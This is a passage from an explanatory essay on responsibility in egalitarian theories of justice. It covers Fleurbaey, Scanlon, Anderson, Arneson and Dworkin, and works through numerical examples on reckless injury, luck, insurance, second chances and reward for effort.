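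Scanlon explains responsibility for tastes in the same way. He gives three reasons for a society to judge its institutions by the goods and conditions they provide rather than by how satisfied people are. People want to form their own preferences, and to some extent they do avoid ones that will only frustrate them. They do not want the government to help form their preferences, and they do not want to pay for other people's preferences when these cost much more than their own. Hana therefore gives up her claim to festivals in return for protection against interference and against having to pay for other people's expensive preferences. She may have little control over her taste. Whatever control she has makes this bargain less burdensome, but the bargain does not depend on it.

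Scanlon and Fleurbaey would agree about Hana but might not agree about Gus. Fleurbaey would treat him because health is a selected functioning. Scanlon would ask whether society had done enough for him, which might mean a label on the ladder, or might include free surgery for anyone who ignores the label. The phrase "doing enough" does not settle which, and Scanlon says people will fill in the details differently for different dangers. Fleurbaey's list of selected functionings is cruder but gives a definite answer. Scanlon uses the phrase partly to restate the disagreement between Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick, who thought a person had been given enough once nobody had violated their rights.

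Alex Voorhoeve agrees with Scanlon that the value of people's opportunities is what matters, but disagrees with how Scanlon measures it. In *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, he argues that we should measure it by the outcomes a person could reach and how well placed they are, given their dispositions, to reach the good ones and avoid the bad ones. A warning label is worth less to Gus if he is habitually careless. *Harmful Choices* poses a dilemma for both Scanlon and Voorhoeve. If people do not fully control how they choose, then some policies that offer a choice do harm, and a choice's value to the chooser cannot explain why the choice matters. That value can explain it only if the Causal Thesis is false. The article proposes instead that a choice matters because it puts people in a position to treat others as they should, or to fail to.

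This dilemma threatens Fleurbaey's selected functionings less, because society equalises them whatever people choose. It matters more for what society delegates to individuals, because there he needs a reason other than control for leaving people with the results.

### Would determinism justify equalising everything?

Arneson accepted that equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare if hard determinism is true. Supporters of equal opportunity can therefore object that, if determinism is true, Fleurbaey's short list would leave a great deal of unfairness in place.

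According to Devooght, Fleurbaey replied that many people want a society with a private sphere where they can form plans and try to carry them out. That wish does not depend on free will. Even if people are not free from causes, he argued, they should be "free from social scrutiny and interference in intimate functionings", such as satisfaction and lifestyle. A government that tried to make Hana as content as her neighbours would have to find out how content she was, whether she was exaggerating, and perhaps whether a cheaper hobby would satisfy her.

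Privacy is a good reason not to equalise satisfaction, but a weaker reason not to equalise income. Tax offices already know what people earn, and could equalise incomes without asking anyone about their feelings. Fleurbaey could reply that people cannot carry out plans if the state cancels every financial gain and loss, which is the freedom argument that Roemer made about the gambler. Fleurbaey could also use Scanlon's point about cost. Both replies rely on reasons other than privacy, and neither shows how much income inequality a society should accept.

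His answer does remove the dependence on free will. Farah, Gus and Hana would get the same whether philosophers proved that every choice is determined or that none is.

### Does it reward recklessness?

Treating Gus seems to conflict with the belief that people who deliberately waste their chances should not make others bear the consequences. Devooght answers with cases that favour helping. Most people would want an ambulance crew to treat a reckless driver rather than leave him to untrained volunteers, a shelter to admit a gambler who has lost everything, and firefighters to save a house even if its owner left a candle alight. Fleurbaey makes the same point with a motorcyclist who crashes without insurance, whom most people would also help.

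Devooght draws on the philosopher S. F. Hartkamp, who argued that people should be free to make some mistakes. Refusing to treat Gus would in effect punish him harshly. A court that wanted to punish him for climbing a ladder would have to ask whether the penalty was proportionate, and would be unlikely to choose a permanent limp. Hartkamp also thought that a world in which every mistake had severe consequences would make everyone anxious.

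Fleurbaey's proposal does not reward Gus, because the surgery only makes him about as healthy as he was before, and he has had the pain and the weeks in bed. But other people have paid £8,000, and if he falls off a ladder every year for five years, they will have paid £40,000 for him and £8,000 for Farah. Devooght's cases are all emergencies, where someone needs help now and the cost is limited. They support rescuing people whatever they did, but give much less support to restoring someone to full equality every time they lose it through their own fault.

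Society could also treat Gus and then charge him for at least part of the cost. The selected functioning is health, and his income above what he needs for food and shelter is a delegated matter, so a charge that left him healthy, fed and housed would be compatible with an equal social outcome. But unless everyone who used a ladder paid the same premium, society would again have to consider whether the accident was his fault, which delegation was supposed to avoid.

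### Who selects the functionings?

The delegation view faces a difficulty that the control view does not. If people are responsible for whatever society leaves to them, society could leave them their health, and a sick person would seem to have no complaint. A legislature could delegate childcare to women and declare it their responsibility. Fleurbaey therefore needs a standard for judging whether society has chosen the right things to leave to individuals.

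Devooght mentions several candidates, including Hartkamp's liberties that belong to a normal life, Sen's basic capabilities, and a standard of urgency that Scanlon proposed in 1975. Scanlon's example was a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although he cares more about the monument than about food, he has a weaker claim to help with building it than to help with getting enough to eat. The strength of his claim depends on how urgent other people can agree the need is, and Scanlon thought this agreement should rest on principles that nobody looking for shared principles could reasonably reject. Women could reasonably reject the childcare law, so this standard would rule it out.

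Devooght leaves the exact line to democratic institutions seeking consensus, and proposes three categories instead of two. Society guarantees a decent diet, a certain degree of health care, minimal shelter and basic education, whatever people do. It offers equal opportunity for less urgent things, such as further education and sport. Individuals are responsible for the rest. The middle category makes the proposal more realistic but also reintroduces responsibility by control, since someone who wastes their opportunity for further education has no further claim.

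Devooght thinks the main objection to delegation is that the list of selected functionings depends on how rich the country is. If the economy declines, people will probably agree on a shorter list, and equality seems to become a luxury. He accepts this as realistic because he says equality is a principle for distributing scarce things, and in extreme poverty the only thing that matters is having enough to eat.

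His answer overlooks the difference between shortening the list and failing to achieve what is on it. A country that can no longer afford ten years of schooling for every child could give every child six, and schooling would still be a selected functioning. Health is a harder case, because people who never get ill stay healthy even when the hospitals have no money, so a smaller budget widens the gap between them and people who do get ill. But the country could acknowledge that it had fallen short and that Farah still had a claim, which it would meet when it could. If it took health off the list instead, her leg would become her own responsibility just because tax revenue had dropped. Acknowledging her claim fits much better with the idea that some needs are urgent.

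### How it differs from a guaranteed minimum and from democratic equality

Devooght's "minimal shelter" and "certain degree of health care" sound like a guaranteed minimum, which in practice may often lead to the same policies as equal outcomes. The two ideas differ once everyone has reached the minimum. Suppose health runs from 0 to 100, the minimum is 60, and basic treatment leaves Farah at 60 while most people are at 90. Farah has all that a guaranteed minimum entitles her to, but she would still have a claim to more if everyone were entitled to equal health. The difference disappears for functionings with a natural ceiling, such as being able to read a letter, because once everyone has the minimum they are equal.

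A guaranteed minimum *income* is even further from Fleurbaey's idea of an equal social outcome. If everyone has at least £12,000 a year, Farah may have to choose between surgery and rent, while a healthy neighbour on the same income doesn't face that choice. Fleurbaey compares what people achieve, so he would notice this difference.

Anderson's *democratic equality* has more in common with his proposal. She would guarantee all law-abiding citizens "effective access to the social conditions of their freedom at all times". Like Fleurbaey, she limits the range of goods society provides, expects people to take responsibility for the rest, and refuses to ask whether they brought their troubles on themselves. Farah and Gus would both get their surgery, and Hana would pay for her own festivals.

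Anderson's reasons are different. She thinks the aim of equality is to end oppression and create a community in which people stand as equals, so that nobody dominates, exploits or excludes anyone else. In her view, goods matter because of how they affect those relationships. According to Hoffmann's *Elizabeth Anderson's Argument That People Must Have the Means to Sustain Their Biological Existence*, Anderson argues that people who lack the means to survive, such as food and medicine, end up in oppressive relationships and cannot take part in civil society as equals, so a democratic state owes them those means.

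Unlike Fleurbaey, Anderson therefore has an answer to the problem of selection. A good belongs on her list if people need it to live as equal citizens, whatever the majority would like. For example, she argues that society would not be obliged to pay for plastic surgery for minor defects in appearance just because everyone would buy insurance for it. Citizens could vote to include the surgery in a national health plan, but nobody could complain of injustice if they voted against it. Gus could complain of injustice if they voted to stop treating broken legs.

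Anderson's concern with relationships also covers wrongs that a list of functionings might miss. A gay couple may be healthy, well housed and comfortably off, and still have to hide that they are gay. She criticises recent egalitarian writers for neglecting such people in favour of beach bums and those with expensive hobbies. Fleurbaey's list does include social integration, but to cover this case it would have to mean much more than having friends and a job.

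The other difference is that Anderson guarantees access while Fleurbaey equalises achievement. If Gus refuses the surgery, Anderson's guarantee has been met because Gus could have had it, although the social outcome is not equal because his health is still worse than other people's. But forcing him to have surgery would be absurd, and the private sphere that Fleurbaey wanted to protect surely includes a person's own body. In such cases Fleurbaey's proposal, like Anderson's, can only guarantee access.

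Even so, it differs from the equal opportunity he rejected. Anderson calls theories like Dworkin's "starting-gate" theories because they give people fair shares at the start of life and then pay little attention to how voluntary agreements affect them. Access "at all times" means that Gus can refuse surgery in May, have it in June, and have it again after his next fall, whereas he would have used up a single opportunity. For competent adults who can refuse help, an equal social outcome differs in practice from equal opportunity mostly in that the offer stays open after someone has wasted it.

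### From responsibility to autonomy

Fleurbaey later stopped treating responsibility as a basic value. In *Fairness, Responsibility, and Welfare* (2008) and a 2012 reply to Roemer, he based his view instead on equal autonomy and respect for people's preferences. Autonomy here requires a decent range of good options and enough competence to choose among them, and a person can have both whether or not their choices have causes. On this view, people are responsible for some things because they could not run their own lives otherwise.

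In 1995 the reason for refusing to compensate Hana was that satisfaction is a private matter. The later reason, based on respect for preferences, is that her low satisfaction does not show that she is worse off by her own standards. She may prefer her life, with its high aspirations and frequent disappointments, to that of a neighbour who is content with television. If society compensated her for being less satisfied than the neighbour, it would be ranking their lives in a way she rejects.

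Society still needs some way to compare people. In his lecture slides *Well-being measurement and fairness*, Fleurbaey argues that the choice of measure is part of the theory of justice, since different principles require different measures. One option is to take a person's income and subtract the most they would give up for good health. Suppose Farah and Gus both earn £30,000 and are both left with a limp. Farah loves walking and would give up at most £6,000 to be healthy, while Gus plays chess and would give up only £1,000. By this measure Farah has the equivalent of £24,000 and Gus £29,000. Hana, who is healthy and also earns £30,000, has £30,000 however she feels about it. Farah therefore has the strongest claim, and the comparison doesn't require deciding whether anyone is at fault for their situation.

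The two new values can conflict when people form their preferences under bad conditions. Carl, the pupil who studies three hours a week because nobody around him ever saw the point of school, does not want to study more. Someone who looked only at his preferences would leave him alone, but someone who cared about his autonomy would ask whether he ever had a real chance to want anything else. They would have reason to spend money on teachers who might interest him in school, even though he has not asked for them.

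## Should people bear the full cost of mistakes and bad luck?

In 1995 Fleurbaey invented a motorcyclist called Bert to show what equal opportunity could permit. Bert had a balanced upbringing, became reckless of his own accord, and seldom wears his helmet because he likes the wind in his hair. He ignores his mother's warning, rides carelessly and crashes. He has no health insurance and will die without an operation he cannot afford. Fleurbaey argued that Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare would not require anyone to pay for the operation, because Bert is fully responsible for his injury.

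Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, describes a more sympathetic rider, who goes without a helmet just once, to feel the wind for a while, and crashes then. Suppose one in 100,000 rides without a helmet ends in a serious head injury. This rider has made a small mistake, but if he has to bear the full cost, he may die for something that the other 99,999 riders do unharmed.

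Writers often pair Bert with the uninsured driver whom Anderson described in 1999. The driver makes an illegal turn and hits another car. The police tell the ambulance crew that he was at fault, and when the crew find that he has no insurance, they leave him to die by the road. Anderson expects the reply that crews should rescue everyone and sort out the blame later, so she moves the case to a hospital, where the driver is on a respirator and a court has found him at fault. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which she takes from the philosopher Eric Rakowski, he has no claim of justice to further care. If he survives but goes blind, the same view allows a post office to turn away his guide dog while admitting those of people blind from birth.

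Fleurbaey thinks leaving the injured driver untreated is a disproportionate penalty, since societies treat even injured criminals. Anderson thinks a state that abandons the driver fails to show him equal respect. She adds that the theory also abandons careful people, such as a parent who, after a run of bad luck, drops an insurance policy to buy food for the family. This is probably her best case, because the parent did nothing foolish.

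Albertsen and Nielsen (2020), in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?*, add two more complaints that people call the harshness objection. One is that abandoning Bert clashes with common intuitions, and the other is that the result is too terrible. To separate the complaints, they imagine Bullet Bob, a professional Russian roulette player who is badly injured. Bob's injury is terrible but hardly out of proportion to the risk he took, so anyone who wants to help him as well needs a reason other than proportion.

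### Can luck egalitarians rescue Bert?

Some luck egalitarians, including Cohen, answer that fairness is one value among several, and that compassion or solidarity may require rescuing someone even when fairness does not. This reply preserves the original theory but doesn't resolve Anderson's complaint, because Bert would get his operation as a kindness and couldn't claim it was unfair if the hospital refused. Fairness could still determine who is helped first. If Bert had hit a pedestrian and paramedics could save only one of them, most people would choose the pedestrian.

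Another reply is to guarantee everyone's basic needs, whatever they have done. Knight (2005), in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, accepts that in such cases "luck egalitarianism gives way to urgent need". He would still charge negligent patients who can afford it, treat prudent patients first when both are in need, and stop subsidising people who repeatedly injure themselves. The theory therefore still affects who is charged and who is treated first, but it no longer determines whether Bert gets his operation, a question on which Knight ends up close to the critics.

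A government could instead make everyone buy insurance. Anderson finds the usual reason for this insulting, because it implies that citizens "are too stupid to run their lives". Knight, following Dworkin, argues that compulsory insurance protects other people. A humane society will treat Bert even if he rides without insurance, which leaves them with the bill. The philosopher Paul Bou-Habib adds that careful people are burdened even before anyone crashes, because they know they might have to pay at any moment.

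This answers the charge of paternalism, but it assumes that other people have a duty to treat Bert, which is the point in dispute. If luck egalitarianism fully described what people owe one another, they could leave him by the road and would have no treatment to pay for. Compulsory insurance therefore needs support from one of the first two replies.

*Lader held-egalitarismen fanden tage de uansvarlige sidste?* (Albertsen, 2013), a Danish article on the objection, uses a trilemma from the political theorist Andrew Williams. People want nobody to fall below a decent minimum, everyone to be free to live as they like, and nobody to pay for other people's choices. Leaving Bert untreated would let him fall below the minimum, treating him out of general taxation would make others pay, and stopping him from riding would restrict his freedom. Albertsen prefers taxes on risky activities. If one bareheaded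 ride in 100,000 leads to surgery costing £50,000, a levy of 50p a ride would cover it. Riders could still go without helmets, and nobody else would pay for their surgery.

This solution keeps most of the original theory, since people who take a risk still pay more than people who avoid it. It is hard to apply to Bert, because nobody can charge for rides that the law forbids, and a tax on motorcycles or petrol would also fall on riders who wear helmets. It also changes what the rider is responsible for, from the crash itself to the average cost of riding as he does. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that luck egalitarians have to decide what people are responsible for anyway, because being responsible for a choice does not settle which consequences should follow from it. An employer could hold a late worker responsible by docking their pay by the minute, making them work twice the time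 they missed, or sacking them. Similarly, a society could hold Bert responsible for his choice by fining him instead of letting him die.

Arneson replaced equal opportunity for welfare with a view that keeps its concern with responsibility but not its concern with equality. He named this view responsibility-catering prioritarianism in a comment on Anderson's article (Arneson 1999). One could write the moral value of helping someone as *b* × *p* × *q*, where *b* is the benefit, *p* rises as the person's life gets worse, and *q* falls as their responsibility grows. Arneson gives no weights, so suppose that *p* is 10 for someone close to death and 1 for someone comfortable, and that recklessness cuts *q* from 1 to 0.5. A unit of benefit to Bert then counts for 5, compared with 10 for the innocent pedestrian and 1 for the comfortable person. If recklessness cut *q* to 0.05, Bert would count for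 0.5 and come last. The theory therefore gives Bert priority over the comfortable person only if responsibility doesn't weigh too much.

Arneson's main example is a park rescue team that can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in a blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly took a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored the warnings and got drunk halfway. He thinks the climbers and tourists obviously have weaker claims than the children. In her reply, Anderson (1999) agreed that the children come first, though partly because adults have special duties to children. She also accepted that people who follow the rules may come before people who abuse them. But if there are enough rescuers, she would save everyone and fine the offenders afterwards. She would not rank organ transplant patients by their conduct. If a liver would give an alcoholic more years of life than it would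 give an innocent hepatitis patient, she would give it to the alcoholic, because she does not want gravely ill people to compete over who has lived more virtuously.

The two therefore agree more on policy than on principle. Both would send a crew to help Bert if one were free, and their disagreement matters most when there are not enough resources to help everyone.

### Who should answer for luck?

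All these replies treat Bert's crash as something he did, but Fleurbaey also regards it as something that happened to him. Dworkin had divided luck into two kinds. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. *Brute luck* is how other risks turn out. Farah has bad brute luck when the storm brings a roof down on her, and Gus has bad option luck when he falls off a ladder he knew was faulty. Dworkin would compensate Farah but not Gus, though he admitted that the difference between the two kinds of luck is one of degree. Insurance connects them, because someone who turns down affordable cover has gambled on not needing it.

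Fleurbaey rejects the idea that people are responsible for option luck, meaning how the gambles they choose to take turn out. If people are responsible only for what they control, as Arneson and Cohen think, a gambler can be responsible for gambling but not for losing. If they are responsible for their tastes and ambitions, as Dworkin thinks, the gambler is responsible for liking risk but not for losing, since "few like losing". Suppose one loser ends up worse off than 90 per cent of people who took the same gamble, and another worse off than 85 per cent. Nobody could justify the difference between them by saying that each preferred the position they ended up in.

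A defender of Dworkin could reply that the gambler is responsible for accepting the terms, including the chance of losing. Fleurbaey agrees that a risky life has to include this chance, and that a government may have to allow some gambles. But he denies that this makes the loser responsible for losing, and he thinks a policy of letting losses stand needs its own justification.

To compensate for luck, a society has to measure it, but a person can be lucky in one matter and unlucky in another. Fleurbaey's *luck factor* combines all of a person's luck into one number. People who were identical in every respect before the outcomes were known are grouped together, then ranked by how well off they would be if society made transfers only before the outcomes were known. A person's luck factor is their percentile in this ranking. In a group of 100 riders with the same homes, habits and attitudes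 to risk, the one who crashes is in the lowest percentile, and has the same luck factor as the unluckiest person in a group of 100 cautious pedestrians. In practice no two people are identical in every respect, so any real measure would have to use rough groups.

The economist Julian Le Grand drew the most direct policy from the idea that people are not responsible for their luck. He proposed that they should bear only the average result of the risks they choose. Smokers who fall ill would get help until they were as well off as the average smoker, and smokers who stay healthy would pay for it. The 50p levy on rides without a helmet follows the same logic. Averaging would help Bullet Bob less, because the average result of repeatedly playing Russian roulette is terrible. Someone who objects to terrible outcomes, and not only to disproportionate ones, must therefore also support guaranteeing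 that people's basic needs are met.

Dworkin objected that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who enjoy a risky life could not have one. Suppose ten friends each put £10 into a pot and draw lots for the £100. If the state then averaged the results, each would get £10 back, so they would have no reason to play.

Fleurbaey answers by counting the enjoyment of risk as part of how well a person's life goes. If the suspense is worth £15 to each friend, the nine losers are £10 poorer but still £5 better off for having played. Sharing the winnings equally would destroy the suspense and leave them with no net gain, so even the losers are better off if the state doesn't intervene. If the suspense is worth only £4, the losers end up £6 worse off, and Fleurbaey would see a case for sharing the winnings. Bert's enjoyment of the wind can hardly have been worth a fatal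 injury, so this approach can treat his case differently from the friends' without holding anyone responsible for losing. Its weakness is that someone has to find out how much people enjoy risk, which conflicts with Fleurbaey's view in 1995 that society should stay out of people's satisfactions.

He has another argument for overriding the choices of gamblers who would regret their losses. An observer who knew in advance how every gamble would end would regard the future losers' bets as mistakes. A government doesn't know who will lose, but in a large population it may know how many will. An impartial observer would need only that number to compare the resulting inequalities, so the government can judge policies as she would. The argument is convincing for serious injuries, but less so for two friends who toss a coin for a concert ticket, because the loser seems to have no complaint even though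 he wishes he had called heads.

Fleurbaey also shows how a society could leave some losses uncompensated without blaming the losers. Suppose 40 per cent of people inherit £100,000 and the rest inherit nothing, and society pools the inheritances so that everyone starts with £40,000. Half the people are cautious and keep the money. The other half invest it, and three in four double it to £80,000 while one in four loses everything. Investors end up with £60,000 on average. Under a rule called conditional equality, society can compare investors by what they would have had if they had been cautious. They would all have had £40,000, so society transfers nothing further, and the losers are left with nothing. Under another rule, egalitarian equivalence, society can use average luck as the standard and give every investor £60,000, much as Le Grand would.

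Conditional equality alone would not cover Bert's operation, because a cautious rider would have worn the helmet and needed no surgery. Fleurbaey mentions a separate reason to help Bert, which is that he has fallen below the threshold of a decent life. So even in Fleurbaey's own theory, the claim that nobody is responsible for their luck is not enough to guarantee the operation.

### Insurance that nobody could buy

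People cannot insure themselves before birth against being born disabled or untalented, so Dworkin's scheme bases taxes and compensation on the insurance they would have bought if they had all faced the same risk. Suppose one person in a hundred has a certain disability, and people who did not know whether they had it would have bought insurance that paid £20,000 a year to those who did. The premium would be £200 a year, so the state taxes everyone that amount and pays £20,000 a year to each person with the disability.

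Anderson worried that this would fail people with very rare conditions, because it might not be rational to insure against something so unlikely. Knight finds the worry perplexing, since cover is cheaper for rarer conditions. If one person in a million had the disability, the same cover would cost two pence a year.

A deeper problem is that rational buyers may insure too little against the worst misfortunes. Suppose a woman has an even chance of being healthy or of having an illness that halves her enjoyment of any amount of money. She has £50,000 to divide between the two possibilities. If her enjoyment of £*x* is √*x* when healthy and ½√*x* when ill, she maximizes her expected enjoyment by assigning £40,000 to health and £10,000 to illness, because she enjoys money more when she is well. To be equally well off in both cases, she would need £10,000 in health and £40,000 in illness. If half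 of a population is healthy and half is ill, hypothetical insurance of this kind takes money from the ill. Fleurbaey credits Roemer with showing that Dworkin's scheme can lead to policies closer to utilitarianism than to equality of resources.

The objection does not apply to every loss. Insurance works well for replaceable property, because a burnt sofa doesn't reduce the owner's ability to enjoy a new one. It also works when money can repair much of the damage. £50,000 is worth more to Bert when he needs surgery than it would ever be otherwise, so a rational buyer would want cover for the surgery. Dworkin's scheme does worst for people with lasting losses that money can do little about, who often have the strongest claim to help.

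Dworkin can't say that the ill person accepted the bargain, because nobody actually made this choice. His buyers are like "souls taking insurance before being incarnated", and the ill person never enjoyed the prospect of being rich and healthy. If the choice had been real, Fleurbaey would give it some weight, since people live with their decisions for years and may value having made them.

### Second chances

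Bert wishes he had worn the helmet, but he may like the wind as much as ever and regret only how the ride ended. Other people regret a choice because they now want a different life. Fleurbaey's chapter *Fresh starts* distinguishes between regret caused by learning something and regret caused by a genuine change in preferences. A heavy drinker who knew the risks and now cares about his health has the second kind. The argument about luck gives him no claim, because he had ordinary luck and got what he wanted at the time. Fleurbaey (2005) argues in *Freedom with forgiveness* that the drinker should still get help, because being able to change one's mind is an important freedom.

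Albertsen (2015), in *Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices*, examines an example from Vansteenkiste, Devooght and Schokkaert. Each of 100 people has 300 units of resources, 150 to spend in each of two periods. Half of them spend everything on healthy activities. The other 50 spend their first 150 on parties, and then 25 of them regret it and turn to healthy living. The example compares people by their *equivalent resources*, the budget that would have brought them to their present position if they had always had their present preferences. The 25 who changed course now see the parties as worthless, so they have equivalent resources of 150, while everyone else has 300.

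The proposed remedy taxes everyone 30 units in the first period, which raises 3,000 units to pay for vouchers worth 120 units each. People who lived unhealthily can spend these vouchers only on healthy activities, so only the 25 who regret how they lived want them.

| | Prudent (50 people) | Regretful (25) | Unrepentant (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent resources without the policy | 300 | 150 | 300 |
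| First period, after the tax | 120 on health | 120 on parties | 120 on parties |
| Second period | 150 on health | 150 + 120 on health | 150 on parties |
| Equivalent resources with the policy | 270 | 270 | 270 |

The cost to the prudent depends on how many people change their minds. If *r* is the share of people with regrets and *t* is the tax, equality requires 300 − *t* = 150 + *t*/*r*, so *t* = 150*r*/(1 + *r*). The tax is 30 if a quarter of the population has regrets and 50 if half does. Albertsen objects that the policy protects some people from their own past by reducing the opportunities of others who did nothing to cause the problem. The claim also grows with past spending on parties, so it would be larger for someone who spent 200 units instead of 150. In a version with three periods, people who turn to healthy living and then go back to parties are compensated twice and spend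 420 units each in total, while everyone else spends 260.

Albertsen's strongest point is that people who now regret the parties enjoyed them at the time. He suggests that a policy could count past enjoyment at half its value instead of ignoring it. In the two-period example, this would cut the tax from 30 to about 17. This seems fairer, although the choice of one half is arbitrary. It also moves the proposal back towards luck egalitarianism, which lets past choices affect what people have now.

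The vouchers also change incentives, even though unrepentant people have no use for them. Someone who always planned to party when young and settle down later would qualify without regretting anything, and could spend 390 units over the two periods, compared with 270 for a prudent person. Arneson and Dworkin both worried about rewarding such behaviour. Fleurbaey finds that the best policy still differs from an unforgiving one when some people misrepresent their preferences. The best policy combines later help with limits on early decisions, such as compulsory saving. These limits reduce the cost of forgiveness, but they also restrict people who will never regret their early choices.

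In health care, forgiveness can conflict with fairness as well as with the interests of the prudent. Calo-Blanco (2012), in *Responsibility, freedom, and forgiveness in health care*, proved that no ranking of policies can always maximise both the lowest *equivalent initial share*, which measures forgiveness, and the lowest *healthy-equivalent consumption*, which measures fairness. A person's equivalent initial share is the smallest starting budget that would have let them do as well as they do now, judged by their present preferences. Their healthy-equivalent consumption is the least consumption they would accept, together with perfect health, in exchange for their present situation.

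The conflict can arise between two people who have no regrets. Suppose Jana and Ivo each have £10,000 to divide between consumption *c* and health *h*, which runs from 0 to 1, and perfect health would cost the whole £10,000. Their preferences come from Calo-Blanco's numerical example. Jana values a situation at *c* × *h*^1.5 and Ivo at *c* × *h*^0.5, so she cares more about health. Without a transfer, she buys £4,000 of consumption and health of 0.6, and he buys £6,667 of consumption and health of 0.33. Their equivalent initial shares are both £10,000, so forgiveness requires no transfer. But Jana's healthy-equivalent consumption is about £1,860, while Ivo's is £3,850. Equalising these would mean moving about £1,840 from Ivo to Jana, which would change their equivalent initial shares to £8,160 for him and £11,840 for her.

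The proof shows that a health service cannot simply add second chances to this standard of fairness. It covers only these two measures, so other forms of forgiveness and fairness may be compatible. The transfer from Ivo to Jana also looks odd in itself, because she could have bought exactly what he bought.

In Calo-Blanco's compromise, a person's shortfall is the gap between their healthy-equivalent consumption and what it would be in the situation they would now choose if they had the largest budget in society. The policy makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the numerical example, scaled to budgets of £10,000, a person who lived like Ivo but now has Jana's preferences starts with a shortfall of £576. A 1.26 per cent tax on everyone pays for treatment, and a cap limits unhealthy consumption to £5,500. Everyone, including the prudent, then has a shortfall of about £58. Ivo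 receives more in treatment than he pays in tax, but he still loses because the cap stops him from spending his money as he likes.

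## Once responsibility is divided, how should effort be rewarded?

Suppose a society has decided to compensate people for their family background but to hold them responsible for how hard they try. *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) shows with a small example that this decision still does not determine how the government should share out its money.

A person's outcome in the example is u = (x + y)z, where y is family background, x is a transfer from the government and z is effort. Background and effort are each either 1 or 3, and the four combinations are equally common. The government has an average of 4 per person to give out. We can think of y as money from the family and x as a grant that can replace it. Effort multiplies both, so one more unit of grant raises the outcome by 1 for someone who makes little effort and by 3 for someone who makes a lot.

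If everyone gets a grant of 4, family background still affects outcomes. Among people who make little effort, those from poor families reach 5 and those from rich families reach 7. Fleurbaey and Maniquet compare two policies, A and B, that remove this difference, and we can add a third, C. Each cell of the table gives the transfer and then the outcome.

| Group | Same grant for all | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
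|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, low effort | 4 → 5 | 5 → 6 | 2 → 3 | 8 → 9 |
| Poor, high effort | 4 → 15 | 5 → 18 | 8 → 27 | 2 → 9 |
| Rich, low effort | 4 → 7 | 3 → 6 | 0 → 3 | 6 → 9 |
| Rich, high effort | 4 → 21 | 3 → 18 | 6 → 27 | 0 → 9 |
| Average outcome | 12 | 12 | 15 | 9 |

Under A, B and C, poor and rich people who make the same effort end up with the same outcome. Everyone therefore faces the same options, which are 6 or 18 under A, 3 or 27 under B, and 9 under C regardless of effort.

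Many other policies would do this too. Let *w* be the total resources, x + y, of each person who makes little effort. Resources average 6 across the population, so each person who makes a lot of effort has 12 − *w*. The two groups' outcomes are *w* and 3(12 − *w*), which average 18 − *w*. Rich people already have 3 from their families, which the government cannot take away, so *w* can be anything from 3 (policy B) to 9 (policy C).

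Neutralising background can make all outcomes equal, as Policy C does, even though equal opportunity is supposed to be an alternative to equal outcomes. Policy B neutralises background just as completely but leaves a gap of 24 between the best-off and the worst-off, compared with 16 if the government had ignored background and given everyone 4.

### Two ways of accepting inequality

All three policies satisfy the *compensation principle*, which requires that people with the same responsibility characteristics reach the same outcome. In symbols, if z(i) = z(j), then u(i) = u(j). This principle applies only among people who make the same effort, so a society also needs a *reward principle* to decide how people who make different efforts should fare.

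The *liberal reward principle* requires giving people with the same circumstances the same transfer, so if y(i) = y(j), then x(i) = x(j). Together with compensation, it selects policy A. All poor people must get the same grant, as must all rich people, and the poor must get 2 more to make up for their background. With an average grant of 4, the poor get 5 and the rich get 3. Fleurbaey called this principle "natural reward" in 1995 because the government adds no artificial bonus for using one's freedom in a particular way. Policy A also passes the envy test if people compare background and transfer together. The two principles are compatible here because a grant can fully replace family money, but in other cases they conflict.

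Under the *utilitarian reward principle*, only the total or average outcome matters among people with the same circumstances. Of the policies that neutralise background, it selects B, because the average, 18 − *w*, is highest when *w* is 3. The government gives 2 to poor people who make little effort only to bring them level with rich people who make little effort. If it cared only about the average, it would give all the money to people who make a lot of effort. The average would rise to 16, but among people who make little effort, the poor would end up with 1 and the rich with 3. Roemer's criterion for equal opportunity also rewards effort in a broadly utilitarian way.

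Neither principle selects C. People would choose it if they valued equality of outcomes for its own sake, or if they thought effort was a circumstance too.

Fleurbaey, in *Vier Konzeptionen von Chancengleichheit* (*Four Approaches to Equal Opportunity* in English), traces the two reward principles to two ideas of what responsibility implies. The liberal idea is that society has no reason to interfere with differences in results for which people are responsible. The utilitarian idea is that society has no reason to object to such inequality, but may still transfer money to raise the total of people's results. If everyone had the same background, a liberal government would leave incomes alone, while a utilitarian one would keep transferring money to the people whose results it would improve most.

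Utilitarian reward doesn't always favour people who work hard. Fleurbaey describes artistic fields in which people with talent or connections succeed whether or not they work, while everyone else has to work extremely hard to succeed. Transfers that make up for a lack of talent then help the laziest people most, so a utilitarian would give them more.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet get a similar reversal by changing the formula to u = 20 − 100/((x + y)z). The best policy for a utilitarian who also neutralises background now gives poor people 6.61 if they make little effort and 3.39 if they make a lot. Rich people get 4.61 and 1.39 respectively. The outcomes are 6.86 for low effort and 12.41 for high effort. This gap is smaller than under policy A, which would give 3.33 and 14.44.

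This example reveals a serious problem for utilitarian reward, which can favour a different policy when the same lives are measured on a different scale. The new formula is 20 − 100/u, where u is the outcome under the old one, so anyone who was better off than someone else on the old scale is still better off on the new one. Yet policy B, which had the highest average, now has the lowest, at about 1.5 compared with 8.9 for both A and C. A government would have to know which scale was correct to decide whether to subsidise or tax effort. This may be manageable when the outcome is income, which is measured in pounds, but welfare has no obvious unit. Liberal reward avoids the problem because it selects policy A on either scale.

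### Who pays when someone works harder?

The main argument for neutrality is that other people should neither gain nor lose because of how someone uses their freedom. Suppose Kim, who comes from a poor family, raises her effort from 1 to 3. Under policy A, her grant stays at 5, her outcome rises from 6 to 18, and nobody else is affected. Under policy B, her grant rises from 2 to 8, so other people give up a total of 6. Under policy C, her grant falls from 8 to 2, so other people gain a total of 6 and her outcome stays the same despite her extra effort.

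Fleurbaey derives equal transfers from the assumptions that the government is impartial and that it does not intervene in matters of effort. An impartial government gives the same transfer to two people who are alike in every relevant respect. If one of them then changes only her effort, the second assumption gives the government no reason to change her transfer, so the two should still receive the same amount.

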